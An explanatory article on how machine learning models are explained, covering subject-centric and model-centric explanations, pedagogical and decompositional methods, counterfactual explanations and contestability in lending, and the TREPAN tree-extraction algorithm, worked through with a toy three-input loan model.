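# Subject-centric, pedagogical and decompositional explanations of machine learning models

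## What an explanation is about and how it is obtained

Machine learning models are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Organisations use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, flag possibly fraudulent tax returns and support medical diagnosis. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples well. The finished model may work, but if it is one of the more complex kinds, nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular loan application failed. An explanation of a model is an understandable account of how it turns inputs into outputs in general or why it produced a particular output.

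Explanations of machine learning models differ in what they are about and how they are obtained, two distinctions that are easy to confuse. A subject-centric explanation concerns one person's case, while a model-centric explanation concerns the model as a whole. Pedagogical explanations are obtained by submitting inputs and recording outputs, and decompositional explanations by examining the model's internal parts. The terms "pedagogical" and "decompositional" come from 1990s research on neural networks. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017), a law journal article, presented the two distinctions together and brought them into the debate about whether European law gives people a right to an explanation.

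### The model as a function

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of input values, the input record x, and returns an output f(x). The raw output is often a number, such as an estimated probability of default, which the lender turns into a decision by applying a cut-off. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, therefore describes an extracted rule as a description of the network together with its decision procedure, such as "predict yes when the output exceeds 0.5". From here on, f stands for the model and its decision procedure combined, so f(x) is the decision.

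Consider a lender whose model takes three yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has a steady income, whether the applicant has no past default, and whether the applicant has lived at the same address for a long time. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model approves anyone with at least two:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

Ana has a steady income, but she once defaulted on a loan and has lived at her address only a short time. Her record is (1, 0, 0), and the model rejects her application. Real credit models have many more inputs and no formula this simple, but with a model this small, anyone can check whether an explanation of it is true.

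The decision boundary is the border in the space of inputs where the decision changes. With two numerical inputs, each applicant is a point on a chart and the boundary is a line across it. Edwards and Veale draw such a chart, with ticks on one side of a dotted line and crosses on the other, and the line bends enough to leave odd pockets of refusal. The lender's model has three yes-or-no inputs, so the eight possible applicants sit at the corners of a cube. The plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.5 separates the four applicants the model approves from the four it refuses.

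Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs without seeing its internals. A company grants it whenever it sells predictions through an online interface. Craven calls a model queried this way an oracle, and calls a single request, which sends one record and returns one class, a membership query. A person with query access to the lender's model could enter Ana's record and see the refusal, then enter other records, but would never see the sum or the threshold.

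From a collection of such answers one can train a surrogate, a simpler model g that imitates f. It might be a short list of rules, a weighted sum of the inputs, or a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions ending in a decision. How well g imitates f is its fidelity, the share of inputs, from a stated set S, on which the two give the same answer:

fidelity = (number of inputs x in S for which g(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of inputs in S).

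A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Suppose we use the rule "approve everyone who has no past default" as a surrogate for the lender's model. The rule agrees with the model on six of the eight possible applicants, a fidelity of 75 percent. It disagrees on the applicant with a clean record and nothing else, (0, 1, 0), and on the applicant with income and long residence but a default, (1, 0, 1). If S is last year's applicants and nobody of either type applied, the same rule has a fidelity of 100 percent.

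Fidelity is also different from accuracy. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, define accuracy as agreement with the true answers, here whether borrowers repaid, and fidelity as agreement with the network's predictions. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad model will reproduce its mistakes, as it should. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, gives a stronger definition, in which a faithful rule set mimics the network by capturing all the information in it. Matching predictions are not enough to show this. The one-question rule above matches 100 percent of the lender's model's predictions for last year's applicants but ignores two of the three inputs that the model uses.

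### One case or the whole model

A subject-centric explanation starts from an input record. Edwards and Veale note that the record need not belong to a real applicant. Ana could ask about her own refusal, or about an invented person who has the same income but has lived in one place for ten years. The explanation can therefore come before or after a decision, provided somebody has access to the model. It can, for example, list the changes that would have reversed the outcome or the past cases most similar to the record.

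A model-centric explanation is the same for everyone. Ana would receive exactly what an approved applicant receives. Edwards and Veale include a good deal under this heading:

- the intentions behind the model, the family it belongs to (a neural network, for instance) and the settings its makers chose before training;
- a summary of the training data and where the data came from;
- the model's performance on data it had not met before, with separate figures for important subgroups;
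- an estimate of its general logic, such as a set of rules or a ranking of the inputs by importance;
- the tests its makers ran, including any screening for undesirable properties.

Edwards and Veale point out that the estimate of general logic must be incomplete, since otherwise the owner could use the simple version and discard the complex one. The lender in the example could do this, because "at least two of the three" describes its model completely. Owners of large models have no such complete description, so any short statement of general logic they publish will be wrong about some applicants.

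Computer scientists usually speak of local and global explanations instead. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) gives the current usage, in which a global explanation accounts for a black box (a system observable only through its inputs and outputs) as a whole, and a local one accounts for a particular output. Edwards and Veale avoid "global" because they expect it to confuse readers from other disciplines. Their category of model-centric explanations is also wider, since it includes accounts that describe no computation, such as a lender's account of why it built the model.

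### Outputs from outside or parts from inside

Decompositional explanations require access to most of the model's structure. A neural network is made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. Diederich describes the basic strategy for such networks as deriving rules for every output unit and every hidden unit (one between input and output), then combining these partial rules into a rule set for the whole network. A regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, is decomposable by design. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, can produce importance scores for its inputs during training, but deep networks need special methods.

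The pedagogical route treats the model as one undivided block and needs only query access. The name misleads many readers, because it has nothing to do with teaching lay people. The model is the teacher and the surrogate is the pupil. Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation from Neural Networks*, glosses the term in this way, as the view that extracting an explanation is itself a learning process. Diederich sets out the lesson step by step for the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest gap it can find:

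1. Train the machine on one part of the data.
2. Take a second part, leave out the correct answers, and run the records through the trained machine.
3. Pair each record with the machine's output.
4. Give these pairs to a second learning algorithm, one that produces readable rules.

The pupil therefore learns only from the teacher's answers, not from the correct ones. Craven likewise treats the network's classifications as ground truth even where they are mistaken, because he wants to describe the network. He named his algorithm TREPAN, which he also reads as "Trees parroting networks". Despite the name "pedagogical", the procedure does not ensure that a person like Ana could follow the result, and a decision tree with several hundred branches still counts as a pedagogical explanation. The more recent name, model-agnostic, avoids this misunderstanding and reflects a practical strength, since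 a method that uses only inputs and outputs works on any kind of model.

Eclectic methods combine querying a model from outside with knowledge of its internal parts. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) gives the example of DEDEC, a method by Tickle and others that first analyses the network's weights to find which inputs the output depends on, then uses that analysis to guide how it learns rules from the network's outputs. Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, runs the training data through the network, records every unit's inputs and outputs, and fits a decision tree to each unit. It then substitutes the trees' rules into one another until the rules depend only on the original inputs.

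Researchers disagree about which methods count as eclectic. Corbett-Clark classes DEDEC as pedagogical because he allows pedagogical methods to use the weights, as long as the rules do not copy the network's structure. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reserve "eclectic" for methods that examine the units but state rules directly between inputs and outputs. HERETIC, which writes rules for each unit and then merges them, looks decompositional by that definition. Al Iqbal lists a method by Sebastian Thrun as pedagogical, although it checks a proposed rule by passing ranges of values through the network's layers and so cannot be run without the weights. The stricter definition, in which a pedagogical method uses only queries, is more useful where access is in dispute, because it identifies the methods an outsider can use without the owner's help.

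All these methods lie on a scale that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, called translucency. Diederich later restated it as the degree to which a network's internal representation is accessible to the extraction technique. The scale runs from techniques that work with every hidden and output unit separately to those that treat the network as a single entity. Translucency describes how much of the model's internals a technique uses, not how clear the model is to people or whether its owner restricts access to it. The lender's own engineers can see all the code but may still choose a pedagogical method because it is simpler to run, whereas an outsider with only query access has to use one.

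### How the two distinctions cross

Edwards and Veale explicitly treat how an explanation is obtained as separate from what it is about, and say that pedagogical and decompositional methods can each produce either kind of explanation. Each of the four combinations has at least one established method.

| | Pedagogical | Decompositional |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject-centric** | LIME: query the model on altered copies of one record and fit a simple surrogate to the answers | Deep Taylor decomposition: follow one output back through a network's layers and divide it among the inputs |
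| **Model-centric** | TREPAN: query the model across the whole range of inputs and fit a decision tree to the answers | MofN: group similar weights at each unit, turn each unit into an "at least m of these n" rule, and combine the rules |

Edwards and Veale cite LIME as a pedagogical system and deep Taylor decomposition as an example of work on decomposing deep networks. Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, which learns a tree by querying a trained network, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed MofN. The lender's model is a rule of the kind that MofN searches for, with m = 2 and n = 3.

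An outsider who can query a model could in principle produce both explanations in the pedagogical column, but both in the decompositional column require the owner's cooperation or a leak. The rows matter to someone like Ana, who wants to know why she was refused. A lender that published every weight in its model would disclose the model completely without telling her anything she could use. A lender could also give each applicant an individual explanation while disclosing very little about how the model works in general.

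The table includes the model's logic but leaves out other parts of what Edwards and Veale call model-centric explanation: the model's purpose, the origin of its training data and the tests its makers ran. These are facts about the organisation's conduct, so neither querying a lender's model nor inspecting its weights will reveal them. Somebody has to have kept the documents and be willing to show them.

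Craven uses "global" and "local" differently from the modern literature, to describe how a method obtains its rules. His global methods extract rules that relate inputs directly to outputs, and his local methods extract rules for individual units inside the network. His thesis therefore classes MofN as local, although its finished rules describe the entire model.

### From rule extraction to data protection

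The distinction between routes grew out of the difficulty of explaining neural networks. Expert systems, the rule-following programs of the 1970s and 1980s, could explain a result by listing the rules they had applied, though Diederich concedes that these lists were often rigid and hard to read. Neural networks had no such rules to list, so researchers began extracting rules from trained networks, starting in 1988 according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues. Many methods followed in the 1990s. Diederich credits the term "decompositional" to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik, published slightly before the survey that made the term standard.

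That survey, by Andrews and colleagues, compared methods on five criteria: translucency, the form of the rules a method can express, its portability across different networks and training procedures, the computation it requires, and the quality of its rules. Quality had four parts: accuracy, fidelity, consistency (whether networks from different training runs yield rules that classify new cases alike) and comprehensibility, which researchers measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each. In *Truth will come to light*, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) extended the scheme to more types of network, such as recurrent ones, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, and to explanations in forms other than rules. They described the field as having been until recently "a disparate collection of empirical results" in need of a consistent theory.

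Researchers adopted only part of the scheme. Corbett-Clark observed in the same year that they commonly used the labels "decompositional" and "pedagogical" but rarely the rest. A quarter of a century later, El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that surveys still sorted methods mainly by translucency. They complained that this conveys little about how a method works, since one pedagogical method may search through candidate rules while another trains a decision tree. They therefore added a classification by technique, and they also added scope, local or global, as a separate dimension. None of the five criteria from 1995 covers whether an explanation concerns one case or the whole model. The omission is understandable, since the field usually produced a rule set for an entire network.

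Edwards and Veale took the distinction between decompositional and pedagogical explanations from this literature, citing the 1998 article, and applied it to a legal problem. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but companies can invoke trade secrets against disclosure. A pedagogical explanation is less likely to meet that objection because it can be built from queries alone.

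Their overall thesis is nonetheless that a right to an explanation is unlikely to fully remedy the harms that algorithms do, because the law is unclear and restrictive about when the right applies, and because the explanations that computer scientists can produce may not be the meaningful information that the law promises. They think subject-centric explanations could let people explore a system and pedagogical ones could avoid disputes over secrecy, but they fear a "transparency fallacy" in which individuals with little time, money or expertise bear the burden of holding systems to account. They would put more effort into building better systems from the start, and into empowering regulators and civil society groups to examine a system as a whole.

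## Subject-centric explanations of a single case

Edwards and Veale distinguish four kinds of subject-centric explanation, each of which answers a different question about the same record. The lender's model approves anyone with at least two of steady income, no past default and long residence. It is small enough to produce all four explanations for Ana, whose application it refused and whose record is (1, 0, 0). All figures about the lender's customers are fictional.

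### Four explanations of one refusal

A sensitivity-based explanation identifies the changes to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, Ana would have got the loan if she had never defaulted or had lived longer at her address.

A case-based explanation consists of the training records most similar to Ana's. Suppose 40 past borrowers in the lender's training data had exactly her record, and 26 of them defaulted and 14 repaid. The lender could show her three of them, two who defaulted and one who repaid.

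A demographic-based explanation describes the people who received similar treatment, using any of their characteristics, not only demographic ones. Suppose the lender refused 200 people last month. Of these, 85 percent had moved recently, 75 percent had a past default and 30 percent had a steady income. Ana's recent move and past default are common in this group, but her steady income is unusual.

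A performance-based explanation concerns how far to trust the model's output for someone like Ana. The model would have refused all 40 borrowers with her record, including the 14 who repaid, so it is wrong about 35 percent of them. If its error rate across all borrowers is 10 percent, it is much less accurate for borrowers like Ana, and she has reason to ask for a human to review her application.

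Subject-centric explanations would not reveal whether the lender applies the same rule to everyone. If it secretly used a stricter model for applicants from one district, each applicant could still receive an accurate explanation of the model that handled their own record. Edwards and Veale consider these explanations poorly suited to checking this kind of consistency. Model-centric information can include cryptographic assurances, which could expose an owner who secretly switches systems.

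Other questions, such as how well the model performs for particular subgroups, also need model-centric disclosures. Ana's demographic-based explanation describes only refused applicants, so she can't learn from it whether the lender refuses people who moved recently more often than others. She would also need to know how many recent movers it approved.

### The nearest record with a different outcome

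The best-known sensitivity-based explanation is the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed as a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law. It states that a person received a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that with other values for those variables, and everything else constant, the score would have been different. Ideally the change is as small as possible. For a record x, a model f and a distance function d, the counterfactual is the record x′ that solves

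minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Suppose d simply counts the inputs that change. The lender's model approves four kinds of applicant, at these distances from Ana:

| Approved record | What differs from Ana's record | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | no past default | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | long residence | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | no past default, long residence | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | all three inputs | 3 |

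Two records tie for nearest, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. The lender breaks the tie when it chooses the distance measure d. If d counts a change in default history as 1 and a change in residence as 2, Ana's explanation is about her default. Swapping the two values makes it about her residence. The lender can also decide which variables are allowed to change. If it excludes past defaults because nobody can undo them, only residence is left, and Ana may never learn that the default counted against her.

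Numerical inputs need a common scale before anyone can add up changes in income and changes in years. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of variable k from its own middle value in the data. A variable that differs widely between people can then change a good deal and still count as near. Summing absolute differences also tends to produce answers in which only a few variables change, and these are easier to explain. The formula fails for yes-or-no inputs like the lender's, because whenever more than half of the people share a value, the median deviation is zero and the formula divides by it.

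To find a counterfactual for a neural network, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Writing s for the model's raw score and y′ for the score they want, they look for the x′ that minimises

λ(s(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises a score that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real record. The method raises λ, the weight of the first term, until the score is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points and keeps the best result, though the others can serve as alternative counterfactuals. The search is fast because it uses the network's derivatives, which requires access to the network's internals, but the definition of a counterfactual requires only queries. Ana could find both of her nearest counterfactuals in three queries by changing one input at a time.

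Researchers had already used nearly the same calculation to fool image classifiers with changes too small for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues take this as a warning that a synthetic record can be very close to the original without describing anything that could exist. A counterfactual should therefore describe a person who could exist, as well as being close to the original record.

They claim two advantages for the method: the recipient need not understand the model's internal logic, and the explanation contains little more than the information needed to change the decision. They concede that a single counterfactual may involve something the person cannot change, and recommend offering several different ones.

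### What the advice takes for granted

Several conditions must hold before a true counterfactual becomes useful advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) begins with the scale used to compare changes in different features. One lender's data might make $5,000 of annual income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data might make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in her job for one more year. On the first lender's scale, the extra income equals 1.6 years, so the lender tells her to stay longer because that is the smaller change. On the competitor's scale, it equals 0.8 years, so the competitor tells her to earn more. Neither scale measures how much money, effort or time either change would take.

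People can also rarely change one variable and hold the others still. If Ana hears only that long residence would have got her the loan, she may stay at her address for years but leave her steady job in the meantime. Her record would then be (0, 0, 1), and the model would reject her again. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone is advised to earn more and does so by changing employer. This resets their length of employment, an input that was not included in the explanation. Advice that helps a person get a loan may also be bad for them in other ways. An applicant who needs the better health insurance that comes with a new job should not stay in the old one just to qualify for a loan.

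The model may not behave as the applicant expects. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant can make every suggested change and still be judged by a different rule when she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues would treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even after the model changes. An applicant can also go too far, because a model might favour people with two to four years in a job and penalise those with five or more. Many lending decisions also have more than two outcomes. An applicant who follows a counterfactual could get a loan at a high interest rate without learning what a cheaper loan would have required, and a lender could pick the rate that suits its profits.

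A lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant, but it would have to collect facts about health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the lender would be intruding on people's lives to respect their choices. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) takes the narrower approach of having lay people compare suggested changes to invented loan applications and learning from their preferences how heavily each person weighs each variable. These weights could replace a distance measure based on other people's data with one based on the applicant's own priorities, though preferences about an invented application may not hold for a real loan.

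A lender can explain the same refusal without looking at the decision boundary. American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, in practice up to four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests looking for the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who just passed. Suppose that 95 percent of the applicants who just passed have no past default and 60 percent have lived at their address for a long time. Ana's largest shortfall is then her default. A lender that follows this guidance would give the default as its main reason, while a lender that reports the nearest changeable counterfactual would mention only her address. Barocas and colleagues worry that counterfactuals limited to what people can change may hide a decision based largely on something they cannot change,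 such as race.

### A refusal surrounded by approvals

Edwards and Veale mark two refused applicants on their chart. One could easily cross the boundary by increasing a single variable enough. The other is in an isolated region of refusals and could leave it by raising or lowering either variable.

Numbers make the difficulty plainer. Suppose a second lender's model uses income and years at the current address, and approves everybody in a broad range except those who earn between €30,000 and €34,000 and have been at their address for between four and six years. Tomas earns €32,000 and has lived in his flat for five years. He would have got the loan if he had earned €2,000 more or €2,000 less, or if he had lived there a year longer or a year less. All four counterfactuals are correct. The lender will probably advise him to wait a year, which sounds reasonable but doesn't reveal that he would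 also have been approved with a lower income or less time at his address. He needs to see all four counterfactuals together to work out that the model rejects a small group of applicants and approves those on every side of it.

Even then he does not know why the pocket is there. It might reflect a few defaults in the training data, or something real about people in his position. Edwards and Veale observe that someone in this situation will naturally start asking model-centric questions about how the model got that shape.

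The opposite case, a small region of approval surrounded by refusals, is more dangerous to the person who acts on the advice. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe an applicant aged 32 with $4,000 in her account who is told that she needs $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. If the decision boundary is irregular, both assumptions can fail even though the counterfactual was correct when she received it, and she cannot tell from the counterfactual whether the boundary is irregular.

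Günther and colleagues would require the provider to attach this information in plain language. Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more would also work, that the advice no longer applies if the applicant opens a checking account, and that a change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the result. It also says that the same refusal and advice apply to applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 marks. A card like this would help Tomas see how small the pocket is by giving the narrow range of incomes and years for his group, but it would not tell him whether the lender can justify the pocket.

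Explanations that simplify the region around a record may serve unusual applicants worst. Edwards and Veale point out that people who find a decision strange enough to query are more likely than average to have unusual data, and that a simplified explanation discards such outliers. A smooth approximation of the area around Tomas might omit the pocket and imply that he should have been approved. A counterfactual that the lender has checked against the model avoids this error. In 2017, Edwards and Veale knew of no empirical research on whether the people who seek explanations are the ones poorly served by them.

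### Whether people understand more

One argument for subject-centric explanations is that a complex model is too large to explain whole, but the part of it around one record may be simple enough to follow. Edwards and Veale add that people can build up a working idea of the system by changing a record and watching the output, which may teach them more than a general description would. Counterfactuals also use a familiar form of thought. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite psychological research that children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how the past might have gone differently.

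Edwards and Veale rely on an experiment in Berry and Broadbent (1987), *Explanation and verbalisation in a computer assisted search task*. It compared interfaces that explained particular cases with interfaces that explained the system in general. Edwards and Veale report that the case-by-case interfaces were far more effective at helping people complete a computer-assisted search. Both kinds supplied the same amount of information, so longer explanations could not account for the difference. However, the participants were using the computer as a tool and could apply what they learned as they went on. Ana has one refusal and perhaps one letter, so the experiment is stronger evidence for letting her explore the model than for sending her a single explanation.

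More recent work tests particular forms of explanation. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI model's help. They assigned each participant at random to one of four groups, which received no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. The experiment had three parts:

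- In the first part, participants saw the house's features, the AI's estimate and any explanation, then guessed the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation.
- In the second part, they saw only the features and had to guess both the true price and the AI's estimate. No group did significantly better than another.
- In the third part, they chose between the AI's estimate and their own. The group with ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters hid three of the ten features.

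Röber and colleagues interpret the first result as improved understanding. It could also mean that people who saw ranges stayed closer to the AI's estimate, which would reduce their errors if, as in the third part, the AI was usually more accurate than they were. The second part tests more directly whether people had learned how the model behaves, and no explanation made a significant difference in that part. The study also does not establish that ranges work better than single values, because the three types of explanation did not differ significantly. It does give some reason to doubt that the usual single-value counterfactual teaches people much about a model.

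Other researchers ask people to rate explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants saw original records beside their counterfactuals and rated each explanation on qualities such as how satisfying it was. Such ratings can help a designer discard confusing explanations, but a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still misjudge what the model would do next. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7 percent of papers proposing a counterfactual method included a user evaluation. Neither of these 2026 experiments asked people to challenge a decision, so the debate about whether explanations help people do that has so far rested mainly on argument.

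### Whether an explanation can overturn a decision

Ana may want the refusal reversed rather than advice for next time. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people use this right. The main objection is that an accurate account of how the model treated one record may not show whether the decision was wrong.

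Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this objection into a set of proofs. They judge a lender by its own aims. A decision is normatively correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The lender cannot know in advance who would repay, so it accepts some risk and sets a threshold τ. A decision is epistemically correct if the lender approves exactly when the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's true data, exceeds τ. Of the 40 past borrowers with Ana's record, 14 repaid. If that rate, 0.35, is the true probability for such people and τ is 0.5, the lender is epistemically correct to refuse her even if she would have repaid.

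Tomas seems to have a better complaint, that people almost identical to him get loans, but it gives the lender little reason to change its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues grant him the strongest version of it, in which he and his counterfactual neighbour should receive the same decision. Since they received different ones, one of the two decisions must be epistemically incorrect, but it may be the neighbour's. The counterfactual therefore proves only that there is an error somewhere near Tomas, and most models err somewhere. The assumption that the two should receive the same decision may also be false. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old has the legal capacity to borrow. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable limits for two other local methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors finds conditions that are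 nearly always enough to fix the model's decision around a record.

Their proofs concern factual errors and set discrimination aside. Counterfactuals can sometimes be more useful for detecting discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that race affected those students' predictions. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the data. For systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistical analysis over explanations of individual decisions.

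Huang and Grote defend counterfactuals within these limits. Their example is Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests used in hiring for low-skill service jobs. To show that he was rejected because of the tests, Behm needed the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better results. He also had to show that his illness caused the poor results and that it did not matter for the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but no such reports might have had no case.

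The counterfactual that would reveal discrimination may also be hard to find. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that would still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her if both were. Testing the two attributes separately would miss this. With k protected attributes, each with one alternative value, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten attributes. A search designed to produce practical advice will leave out race and sex, since an applicant can't be advised to change them. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also choose one that doesn't reveal the discrimination.

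The two papers disagree partly because they apply different standards. Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. Tomas's four counterfactuals could reasonably justify a review, because a lender should be able to account for an island of refusal, but still not justify a reversal.

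Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that they think can meet the higher standard. The simplest is evidence that an input is wrong. If the default on Ana's file belongs to someone with the same name, her true record is (1, 1, 0) and the model approves it. The lender can then defend the rejection only by doubting its own model. The counterfactual about her default would have pointed her to the mistake only if the lender had happened to choose it over the one about her address. Huang and Grote therefore think that asking applicants to check their recorded data is a better way to find such errors.

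Another kind is evidence about something the model does not consider, such as several years of rent paid on time. This can justify lending to Ana even though the model handled its three inputs correctly. But the lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so in practice Ana has to persuade somebody.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and 30 of them approve an applicant while 70 refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model drawn at random from this procedure has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about the applicant. The outcome therefore depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a human to review it. It is a weaker reason to reverse a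 refusal, because the 30 models that approved the applicant may be the wrong ones.

Freiesleben and colleagues present this as going beyond explainable AI, but some of it fits Edwards and Veale's broader idea of a subject-centric explanation. The rate of disagreement about one applicant is a performance-based explanation, since it describes how reliable the output is for that record. Both 2026 papers also recommend letting people submit a limited number of altered versions of their own records, the exploration Edwards and Veale favoured. Behm could then have tested his suspicion about the personality test without depending on an employer's choice of counterfactual. Huang and Grote would cap the number of queries, partly because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model. They would also provide case workers, since people who know their own circumstances well may not know which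 of them matter.

These measures still depend on a person being able to use the result to challenge the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies five types of obstacle to challenging an algorithmic decision and finds that research and regulation concentrate on only one, not knowing why the decision was made. A person who knows why also needs access to evidence, a forum that will hear the challenge, clear standards for judging it and an effective remedy.

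## Pedagogical explanations learned from a model's answers

Eight queries are enough to explain the lender's model completely, because only eight different applicants are possible. An outsider can submit each record once and write down the decision:

| Steady income | No past default | Long residence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
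| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

Every approved record contains at least two 1s and every refused record contains fewer. The outsider can therefore read the rule "at least two of three" from the table without seeing any code.

Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the table. Ten inputs need 1,024 queries, 20 need about a million and 30 need about a billion. Numerical inputs such as income make the table longer still. Explaining a realistic model therefore requires querying a sample of the possible combinations of inputs and using a learning algorithm to generalise from the answers. Pedagogical methods differ mainly in which combinations they query and what kind of surrogate they fit.

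### TREPAN: a tree for the whole model

Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN in 1996. It takes a trained neural network and the network's training data, and grows a decision tree as follows:

1. It submits every training record to the network and replaces the true answer with the network's answer.
2. It picks the leaf (an end point of the tree) where a further question could add the most fidelity. The score for a leaf is the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those inputs that the tree currently gets wrong.
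3. If too few training records reach that leaf, it makes up more. Each invented record meets all the conditions on the path to the leaf, and its other values are random draws from the training data's distribution for each input. The network supplies the answers.
4. It finds the single-input question that best separates the network's two answers, then tries to improve it by extending it into a question of the form "at least m of these n conditions".
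5. It queries further invented records at each new leaf to check whether the network gives nearly all of them the same answer. If so, the leaf is final. If not, it joins the queue for expansion.

The second step is best-first growth. Suppose 40 percent of inputs reach one leaf, where the tree is wrong about 10 percent of them, and 10 percent reach another, where it is wrong about half. Multiplying the two fractions for each leaf gives scores of 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second leaf first. It stops when the queue is empty or the tree reaches the user's size limit.

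For the lender's model, TREPAN could start with the question about steady income. Of the eight possible applicants, three of the four with steady income are approved, and one of the four without it. Requiring both steady income and a clean record separates approvals from refusals better. Adding long residence to the list and requiring any two of the three conditions separates them perfectly. The finished tree has one question, whereas a tree that tests a single input at a time needs five to express the same rule.

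The invented records give TREPAN an advantage over algorithms that learn a tree from data alone. Those algorithms have fewer records to work with as the tree gets deeper, so they often choose the lower questions badly. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 records before choosing any question.

Craven and Shavlik tested it on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins), finding protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units. For comparison, the table includes C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the true answers.

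| Task | Inputs | Records | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

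On all four tasks, the tree trained on the network's answers was more accurate than the tree trained on the true answers, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The fidelity figures come from real records that Craven and Shavlik set aside for testing. They are high, but the tree's answer still differed from the network's on one promoter record in seven.

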